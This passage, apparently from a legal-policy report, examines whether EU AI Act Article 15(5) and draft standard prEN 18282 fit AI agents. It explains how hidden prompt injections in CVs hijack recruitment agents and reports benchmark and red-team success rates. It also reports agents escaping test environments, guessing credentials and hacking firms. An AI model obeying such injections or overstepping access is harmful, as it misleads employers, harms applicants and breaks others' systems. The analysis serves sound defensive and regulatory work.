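The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. Article 15(5) covers any input designed to make the model err, however large the change, while the draft requires a small perturbation, which would exclude half a page of hidden instructions in a CV. The draft fills this gap by defining prompt injection, a term the Act does not use, in both its direct and indirect forms. No heading in clause 10 names prompt injection, though, so the measures against it are probably in the short clause on generative models or among those for adversarial attacks.

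On data poisoning, the Act mentions only the training data set. The draft also covers data used in inference, which is the model's operation after training, and in retrieval, which means looking up documents during use and adding them to the model's input. Agents retrieve documents constantly. A CV with hidden instructions could therefore count as both indirect prompt injection and poisoned retrieval data. The draft may prescribe different measures for each, so a cautious provider would apply both sets.

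The draft and Article 15(5) also differ slightly on who counts as an attacker. The draft takes its definition of cybersecurity from recital 76 and refers to "malicious third parties", whereas Article 15(5) uses the word "unauthorised". A curious applicant who tests whether the agent will follow a harmless instruction may be unauthorised without being malicious.

The free sample of the draft ends before any definition of model poisoning or "model flaws", the term in Article 15(5) that most needs one. The draft's definitions cannot limit that Article's general duty of resilience, even where they are narrow.

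### What the draft excludes and what it leaves to providers

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, which it defines only as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the description of the drafting project, also excludes it. This is reasonable because other standards already cover servers, networks and passwords.

The boundary is much harder to draw for an agent than for an image classifier, because an agent's hard limits are set in the scaffold. A rule that the recruitment agent may email only people in the applicant database is ordinary access control, but it is also one of the better protections against instructions hidden in a CV. CEN-CENELEC does include the interaction of models and data with their operational environment, which is a reasonable argument for treating such a rule as AI-specific. If the final text excludes such rules, a provider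 could follow the standard closely and still sell an agent with far too much access, though it would have no presumption of conformity for the part the standard leaves out.

The draft also lets providers depart from its measures, because AI security techniques are not equally mature for all systems. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative if it justifies this in the technical documentation. Agents probably need this flexibility more than most products, since a rigid list written in 2026 would soon be out of date. But nobody outside the company checks a recruitment agent's documentation before sale, so a poor justification could go unread until something goes wrong.

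The draft states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. This matches the more realistic reading of Article 15(5), under which a single successful attack does not prove that the provider breached the Article. Some attacks will probably succeed against an agent that reads thousands of documents from strangers, so the provider's choice of which risks to accept under clause 9 may matter as much as any particular measure.

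The draft is slightly broader than the law because it includes organisational measures, which Article 15(5) does not mention. Its scope covers "organizational and technical solutions", but the annex on organisational controls, such as adding AI to a company's information security management, is only a recommendation.

### After the enquiry

The enquiry in Germany ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026) shows the draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months late and lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry or a revised text.

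The publication date of prEN 18282 may depend on whether it skips the Formal Vote, the second ballot that European standards normally go through after the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip this vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing straight after publication. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will take this route. If it does, anyone who commented that the clause on generative models is too thin may have to wait for the second edition, and providers will have to work with the first until then.

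According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of a published standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. Commission officials also attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standard.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of the timing. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published in mid-January 2027 would gain its legal effect in April, more than seven months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Providers could finish paperwork in that time but might struggle to redesign an agent. The review could take longer, since experts agree less about AI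 security than about quality management.

### The Ombudsman's request for transparency

Private organisations are writing the standard that will largely determine what Article 15(5) means in practice. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained about their process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the complainant wanted public access to the standards committees' minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests among participants.

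Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews their work meaningfully and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later her office publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

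The request does not bind the Commission and is unlikely to delay prEN 18282. Its practical value for agents would be that outside researchers could see why the drafters gave generative models so little space and whether anyone proposed more. Security researchers without a seat on a national committee can currently buy the draft but cannot follow the argument behind it.

### Other standards that providers can use

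ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. prEN 18282 cites it as a draft and uses its definition of data poisoning with slight changes. A provider that sells outside Europe may find ISO/IEC 27090 useful, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026) is further along. ETSI is the third of the EU's recognised standards bodies and works mainly on telecommunications. The September 2025 version is 16 pages long, and Slovenia published its national adoption in January 2026. The standard covers models as well as systems, but is not aimed at academics who build AI systems only for research.

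The letters "EN" mark it as a European standard, but not necessarily a harmonised one. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted only the quality management standard as harmonised under the Act. A provider can still cite ETSI's requirements in its technical documentation as evidence of good practice, but it must make its own case that they are enough to satisfy Article 15(5).

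## The main views on whether the requirement fits agents

Officials, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether Article 15(5) suits AI agents, partly because they are answering different questions. The European Commission argues that the law already covers agents. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that it mostly does, but think it was designed for a different kind of product and does too little to address misuse. Nannini and colleagues take the requirement as it stands and ask how an agent could meet it. They conclude that the important limits have to be outside the model. All three could be right, since a law can apply to a product and fail to address its worst weakness, yet a careful provider can still comply with it.

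### The case that the existing rules suffice

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents" (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act). Its case starts from the definition of an AI system, which is technology-neutral and covers agents without naming them. An agent in the high-risk class must therefore meet the high-risk requirements like any other system. Nannini and colleagues also accept that the definition covers agents. In their account, tool use, planning and independent action amplify certain risks, but the existing framework already addresses those risks "in principle".

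Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position because the Act's definition of an AI system might miss actions that agents take autonomously. This worry seems exaggerated, since the definition includes decisions that can influence virtual environments, such as a decision to book an interview.

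Technology-neutral wording has an advantage in security law because a general duty of resilience covers new attacks as soon as they appear, including those nobody had imagined when the Act was proposed in 2021. The Act took more than three years to become law, while attackers change their methods within months. On this view, the detail belongs in standards, which are easier to revise than legislation.

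The European Commission also describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof", partly because the Commission can amend some of it without new legislation. It can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, which it must review every year. Adding uses could bring more agents under Article 15(5). However, the Commission cannot amend the Article itself this way, so adding an attack to those listed there would require a legislative amendment.

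There is some evidence that the standards will supply the missing detail. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts, report that CEN and CENELEC have publicly acknowledged that agents raise their own compliance problems. They also note that the cybersecurity draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk, which matters for agents that write and run programs. But security researchers' main catalogues of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting cycle, and the working documents did not yet reflect them. The version that went to public enquiry in May still had no heading on agents, tools or permissions.

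### What the Commission said in 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, defended the Act several times in 2026. In April she said that it covers agents "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI, along with its transparency rules (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). In June she told Axios that the Act did not need updating for agents (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026).

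Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that its models had hacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes that case and adds that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required on an earlier escape in May. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for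 information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen continued to defend the Act that autumn, calling it a strong basis for dealing with AI bots (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). On 9 October she told Reuters that it could address rogue AI systems because it covers the whole life cycle of AI models. In the same interview, she rejected some technology companies' complaint that the rules were already out of date, arguing that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News, 2026, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue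 systems*). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules and was asking companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

These autumn statements mainly concern general-purpose models, especially the most powerful ones, and barely cover high-risk systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The Commission told Soares that model developers' duties run from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Article 15(5), by contrast, will apply from December 2027 to companies such as the recruitment agent's provider, which may never have trained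 a model.

Virkkunen was also describing a different danger from the one Article 15(5) covers. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that she told European Newsroom the current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity, and that she mentioned agents that had left their test environments. In those incidents an AI system attacked somebody else, whereas Article 15(5) is about outsiders who attack the AI system. Her confidence is therefore weak evidence that Article 15(5) fits agents. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (2026), an AFP story, reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks. This part of the argument does apply to agents, because Article 9 imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems and nothing in it depends on the technology.

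Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape during laboratory tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, focused on the moment when a company places something on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers exist but that the AI Office needs more resources and political backing to use them.

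### Official guidance on agents

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published any guidance specifically on agents or explained how Article 15(5) applies to them. The closest thing is an answer on the Commission's help site, which describes the Commission's views as "only preliminary". An earlier version of the answer gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. The Commission has since corrected the dates but kept the word "preliminary".

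The Commission's answer is most specific about models. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer, and the Commission lists the passages on agents in its code of practice for general-purpose models. Its only sentence on high-risk agents mentions additional requirements on safety and trustworthiness, but not cybersecurity. The draft guidelines of May 2026 help a provider work out whether its agent is high-risk, but not how to secure it.

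More may follow. The AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. On 16 November it presented agents and AI companions to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers, as two topics on which it might seek advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. In July, the Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* promised a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors such as energy, health and finance can test AI before using it. The plan's published summary does not mention agents.

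The missing guidance is a bigger problem for the Commission's position than any particular gap in the Act's wording, because broad rules work only if somebody supplies the detail in time. A provider designing a recruitment agent today for sale in December 2027 has only the Act, a draft standard and its own judgement to work from.

### The case that the Act aims at the wrong targets

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was designed for a different kind of product. In their reading, it tacitly assumes that a system's boundary can be defined when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. They think these assumptions may work for conventional AI but become "brittle" for agents. The recruitment agent fits none of them well. It reads websites its provider has never seen, the employer may connect a new tool next month, and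 the company that trained the model may replace it with another version.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version performed much better at Anthropic, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the problems in the original experiment occurred throughout the agent's work, not in a single wrong output.

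The vending machine case also shows that Article 15(5) can be awkward to apply to agents. The machine's customers got their bargains through ordinary conversation. A lawyer could argue that nobody had authorised them to change the prices, and that an agent so easily persuaded has a vulnerability. Another could argue that the agent was simply bad at selling, and treat that as a question of accuracy or robustness. The list of attacks in Article 15(5) does not settle which argument is right.

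Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures. That code is voluntary and is written for model developers. The more detailed security expectations therefore fall on the company that trained the model, even though the agent's provider chooses its tools and grants its permissions.

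The list in Article 15(5) is open to the same criticism. Four of its five entries concern a model, its training data or the components used to train it, and none mentions tools, permissions or stored memory. The general duty still covers attacks through those parts, but a provider with a limited budget will test for the named problems first. It could test for all five without checking whether the recruitment agent needs to be able to email strangers.

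Other groups have raised related doubts. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded in its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues quote it. The European technology policy committee of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, questioned in an October 2025 policy brief whether existing oversight mechanisms are adequate for agents. These views are not all independent, since Gardhouse and Oueslati are both senior associates at The Future Society. The think tank's prediction also came before the public draft of the cybersecurity standard, which at least defines indirect prompt injection.

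The critics' case is stronger on enforcement than on wording. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on industry self-regulation, that authorities look at systems only intermittently, and that public expertise is in short supply. An open-ended duty protects job applicants only if someone eventually checks whether the provider has met it, and no outside body examines a recruitment agent before it is sold.

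The critics also differ on the remedy. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to "change course, and soon". In a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and others asked EU leaders to fully enforce the existing rules for the most advanced models, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. Some of the critics' demands for these models therefore require no new law.

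### The case for limits outside the model

Nannini and colleagues complain that scholars who find the Act under strain have largely ignored the standards and product safety procedures through which companies will comply with it. They set out what a provider should do, starting with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Most agents share the same basic design, so the rules that apply depend more on the agent's field, its actions and whose rights they affect.

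On cybersecurity, their central demand is "privilege minimization outside the generative model". Privileges are access rights, such as permission to read a database or send email. Because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a separate component that an attacker cannot manipulate with prompts has to control which tool calls go through. For example, it could restrict the addresses that the recruitment agent can email.

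Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard implementing the cybersecurity requirement for agents with tools must deal with privileges in this way. They base this on the Act because confidentiality rules prevented them from citing the draft standard's clauses. Their argument is therefore about what the standard should contain, and the free sample of the public draft does not show whether the drafters agreed.

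Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent does after it has gone into use, for example because its memory fills up or it adapts to feedback. Suppose the recruitment agent stores notes on which candidates recruiters turned down, and after six months it ranks graduates of certain colleges lower. If the provider foresaw this kind of adaptation and can trace it to particular notes, it can inspect and correct the change. If it cannot trace the change, it cannot tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed before sale or has undergone a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

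This conclusion does not mean that high-risk agents are unlawful, because a provider can avoid the problem by limiting what the agent remembers, keeping dated copies of its memory and logging its actions. But it matters for Article 15(5) because somebody could cause the drift on purpose. A provider that cannot explain why the rankings changed also cannot rule out that an outsider has been feeding the agent false information for months.

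Limits outside the model can stop an email to the wrong address, but they cannot easily detect a corrupted ranking, because a list of five names looks the same whether or not hidden text in a CV produced it. Yet the recruitment agent is high-risk because it ranks candidates. The approach of Nannini and colleagues is therefore more convincing for an agent's actions than for its judgements.

### When an agent oversteps without an attacker

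Article 15(5) is directed at "unauthorised third parties". Suppose the recruitment agent lacks salary information, finds a payroll database on the employer's network, guesses the password and reads the file. Nobody asked it to do this or tampered with it. The agent is not a third party to itself, and the Act does not treat it as a person who could be one. On the natural reading, Article 15(5) does not cover this behaviour.

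The Gemini incident had the same structure. From the three companies' point of view, an outsider had entered their systems, but Article 15(5) would protect a high-risk AI system from intruders, not other people's computers from the AI system. Even if the model had been part of a high-risk product already on sale, the provisions on risk management, human oversight and robustness would have fit better.

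Article 15(5) could still indirectly require a provider to deal with such behaviour. An agent that sometimes guesses passwords unprompted will probably do so more readily if a document suggests it. An outsider could exploit that tendency, which is arguably one of the "model flaws" on the Article's list. The same safeguard would often work in both cases, because an agent with no network access to the payroll database cannot read it, whether or not an outsider has manipulated it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a similar suggestion to Soares about the laboratory incidents. He thinks regulators should clarify which measures they could demand, which might include restricting internet access until a company has fixed the safety problems.

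The distinction between an attack and a mistake still matters after an incident, because an authority applying Article 15(5) would have to show that an outsider was involved, or at least could have been. If the provider kept no record of what the agent had read before it acted, the authority and the provider may both be unable to tell which it was.

### Six questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, and the answers need not all favour the same side.

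1. Does Article 15(5) give providers enough direction on instructions hidden in CVs, emails and web pages? The Commission can point to the general duty, and the critics to a list that never names the attack.
2. If an attacker gets an agent to misuse a tool that it has permission to use, is the excessive permission a vulnerability under the Article? Nannini and colleagues treat permissions as the heart of the matter, but the list does not mention them.
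3. Do "confidentiality attacks" include cases where the agent itself sends the secret out, for instance in an email or a link it has written?
4. The Article's definitions of poisoning refer to training. How far does it protect an agent that loads new tools, software packages and memories long after training has ended?
5. Can any combination of defences make an agent resilient enough to sell while leaving it useful? The case for limits outside the model depends on this more than the other two do.
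6. When one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third connects it to its own systems, who has to secure which part, and under which law?

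## Instructions hidden in content the agent reads

Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, which *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) counts among the top security risks for AI agents. In the indirect form, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or CV that the agent will later read. It matters to providers whether this falls under one of the attacks the Article lists, because the draft standard follows that list and many test plans probably will too.

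### From a planted sentence to a booked interview

An attacker starts by planting an instruction where the agent is likely to read it. A job applicant, for example, can put one in a CV to outrank better candidates. The applicant needs no password or access to the employer's systems, because the employer asks strangers to send it documents. Applicants who do this usually hide the text from human readers, such as by using white letters on a white background or type too small to see.

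The agent then retrieves the document. Software that extracts text from a PDF generally ignores its colour and size, so the scaffold adds the hidden sentence to the context window along with the applicant's education and work history. A recruiter who opens the same file sees an ordinary CV.

The model now processes the applicant's instruction together with the provider's rules and the recruiter's request. If it follows the hidden instruction over the rules, it ranks the applicant first. The scaffold then uses its own permissions to book the interview, send the invitation and notify the recruiter that it has found a strong candidate. A different instruction could have triggered a different tool, which is why the attack is more serious for agents than for chatbots.

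A hidden instruction can also fail at any stage. The agent may never open the page, the extraction software may drop the text, the model may ignore the instruction, or the scaffold may block the resulting action. Except for the model ignoring the instruction, these outcomes depend on fairly ordinary software, much of which the draft standard leaves to other standards.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, credits Greshake and co-authors with first describing the indirect form in 2023. Their work shifted attention from what users type to the material a system retrieves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, mention two well-known cases: attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, and academics who used injected instructions in 2025 to manipulate peer review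 of their papers.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the agent instructions through its own interface. Indirect injection falls more clearly under Article 15(5), because whoever writes a CV or website is an outsider, while the person typing into the interface may be the deployer's own recruiter. Applicants could also attack directly if the agent interviewed them by chat.

### Older attacks that look similar

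An adversarial example against an image classifier is also an input prepared to mislead a model. The attacker typically changes many pixels slightly, often using a copy of the model to compute which changes will have the most effect. A person sees the same picture, but the classifier picks the wrong label from a fixed list. An injected instruction, by contrast, is usually written in ordinary language and can be any length. It works through its meaning and can cause any action that the agent's tools allow.

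The boundary is less clear in laboratory research, where researchers have computed strings of text that hijack a language model but look like nonsense to people. These strings are closely related to the doctored photograph. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the methods that rely most on such computation need a copy of the model and work less well on larger, newer models. Zhang and colleagues found no such strings in the real CVs they examined.

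Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In both attacks, an attacker gets a system to treat data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

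A team that believes in the comparison will look for an equivalent fix, perhaps buy a filter, and wrongly assume the problem is solved. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

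This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, and he words it as a strong possibility. It supports both reading Article 15(5) as a duty to reach an acceptable level of remaining risk and the Joint Research Centre's warning that some high-risk systems may be unable to comply.

### How AgentDojo measures the attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the most popular test of indirect injection against agents that use tools. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outside address. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

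In each case, the injected text sits in a place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email in the inbox. The agent then works on the user's task, and ordinary program code checks what has changed, for instance whether the security code has left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three scores:

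- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the attacker's behalf.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

All three measures bear on Article 15(5). An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, but its low benign utility would show that it did no useful work. An attack can also disrupt an agent's work without achieving the attacker's goal, which still alters the system's "performance". In 2024, most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

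The best agents of that year completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tools' output. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

*SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in a later version of AgentDojo, with all the growth in the office suite. *AgentDyn* (2026) objects that most of the tasks are simple, with an average of three steps. The larger problem is that the standard attacks are out of date. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 fixed, pre-written attacks no longer worked on the leading models. If a provider's technical documentation reports a near-zero success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks, that is therefore mainly evidence that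 the agent resists old attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected this and designed the framework so that others could add attacks tailored to a particular defence. None of AgentDojo's four settings involves recruitment.

### What the public competitions found

Competitions come closer to real attacks because participants can see what fails and try something else. Microsoft researchers and others organised one, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), because few evaluations of defences had used attackers who adapt. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two very large competitions on agents with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second.

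| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

In the 2025 challenge, every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. A session can contain many attempts. Counted per attempt, about 3.4% of all attacks succeeded, close to the Arena's 3.2%.

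In most of the Arena's scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give no sign of the attack. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to look further. An employer that checks only the recruitment agent's closing report would miss this kind of attack, so the report alone is a poor way for the provider to "detect" attacks under Article 15(5).

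Participants successfully attacked all 13 models, with success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between resistance and general capability, and they think the developer's training methods matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a commentary by the US government centre that helped with the analysis, suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model. They may also burden some providers, since a company that built its agent on an easily hijacked model when a much more resistant one was available would need to show that its other safeguards made up the difference.

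Attacks also carry over from one model to another. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks collected from a weak model, Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A job applicant who does not know which model the recruitment agent runs on could therefore practise on a public model that is hard to attack.

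None of these rates measures how often attacks succeed in real use. Arena participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Several developers sponsored the contest and employed some of the paper's authors, although participants did not know which model they were attacking. However, the number of successes kept rising roughly in step with the number of attempts, so participants do not seem to have run out of new ways to attack.

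The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, states that Gray Swan repeated the Arena five times between January and August 2026, and mentions a larger contest against agents as companies deploy them. By autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, though Kurakin and colleagues still succeeded with stronger automated attackers.

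### How well a doctored CV works

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the CV attack under controlled conditions. They had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, and added one sentence to one CV that gave the candidate no new job qualifications. In some rounds the sentence only praised the candidate, while in others it told the model to rank the candidate first.

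When all ten applicants had the same experience, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the doctored CV up by about four places on average, whether the added sentence was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, moved it up by 0.6 places for the praise and 2.4 for the instruction. In another test, where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, the instruction moved a less experienced applicant up by an average of 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 on GPT-4o-mini.

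Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones this way. That seems to understate the effect of the explicit instruction on DeepSeek-V3.2. A rise of 6.5 places puts even a CV that would have ranked last of ten between third and fourth, so it must usually have passed several of the five better-qualified applicants.

The advantage shrinks as more people use the trick, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about eight in ten equally qualified applicants used it. The experiment covered one job and two short sentences, and neither model was acting as an agent with tools. The exact figures will therefore not carry over to a real product, but the mechanism probably will.

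Zhang and colleagues identified hidden text meant to influence automated screening in 2,030 of 196,682 CVs, or about 1%, from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a CV, and it may have missed others. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

More than 90% of these CVs contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Applicants were already using this trick in 2019 against software that counted keywords. Only about 140 CVs contained something like a command. At these rates, an employer that receives 10,000 applications would get about a hundred manipulated CVs, seven of them with something like a command.

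A recruiter who reviews the result may not notice anything wrong. Wirth tested two versions of a Qwen model on three fictional candidates for a data science job. Without an attack, both chose the candidate with a doctorate and the right skills. He then hid a command in the CV of the worst candidate, whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both recommended him. The standard version credited him with made-up Python experience, which a recruiter could have caught by checking the CV. The version trained to reason step by step gave a subtler justification, describing him as a native German speaker who would fit in easily at an office in Mannheim and as the "clear, strategic choice".

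When the hidden text was more convoluted, the reasoning version repeated part of the instruction in its recommendation, which revealed the manipulation. This was a small case study on one family of models, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It is still a warning to any provider that relies mainly on a human reviewer to protect against hidden text, because a recruiter may accept a persuasive justification without opening the CV.

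### Which words of Article 15(5) fit

The draft standard's definition of an adversarial example relies on a "small perturbation", which fits these attacks badly. Engineers can measure how much each pixel in an image has changed, but there is no obvious equivalent for the meaning of a text. One added sentence is small next to a two-page CV, so a short injection would meet the definition while a longer one making the same attack would not. The definition also depends on knowing what a typical input looks like, which is hard to say for the open web.

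"Model evasion" fits better. The CEN-CENELEC definition sets no limit on size, and it can include tool calls because it refers to the behaviour of the whole system. A recruitment agent should rank people on merit, and the hidden text changes that. The phrase "on specific input" in the definition is awkward because an instruction in one CV can also change how the agent treats the others, which nobody has tampered with. In Wirth's test, the hidden text instructed the model to present rival candidates negatively, and the reasoning version dismissed the strongest rival's research as "narrowly focused". The sensible answer is to treat the whole batch of applications as the input.

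The Act's own wording, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", is wider than either definition in the draft. The Act defines input data as data provided to or "directly acquired" by a system, which the system uses to produce an output. That includes both a CV that an applicant uploads and a website that the agent fetches. The applicant has plainly designed the hidden text for a purpose, but whether it caused a "mistake" is open to dispute. A provider might argue that the model made no mistake, because developers train models to follow instructions and this one did.

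That argument is probably wrong. The agent is meant to assess applicants, and it fails at that if its model lets one of them dictate the assessment. The argument is a little stronger if the hidden instruction is only to take a harmless extra action, such as sending a polite email, because the ranking may still be correct. But Kurakin and colleagues count any tool call unrelated to the user's task as a failure, even a harmless one, partly because attackers could chain several innocent-looking steps together to cause damage.

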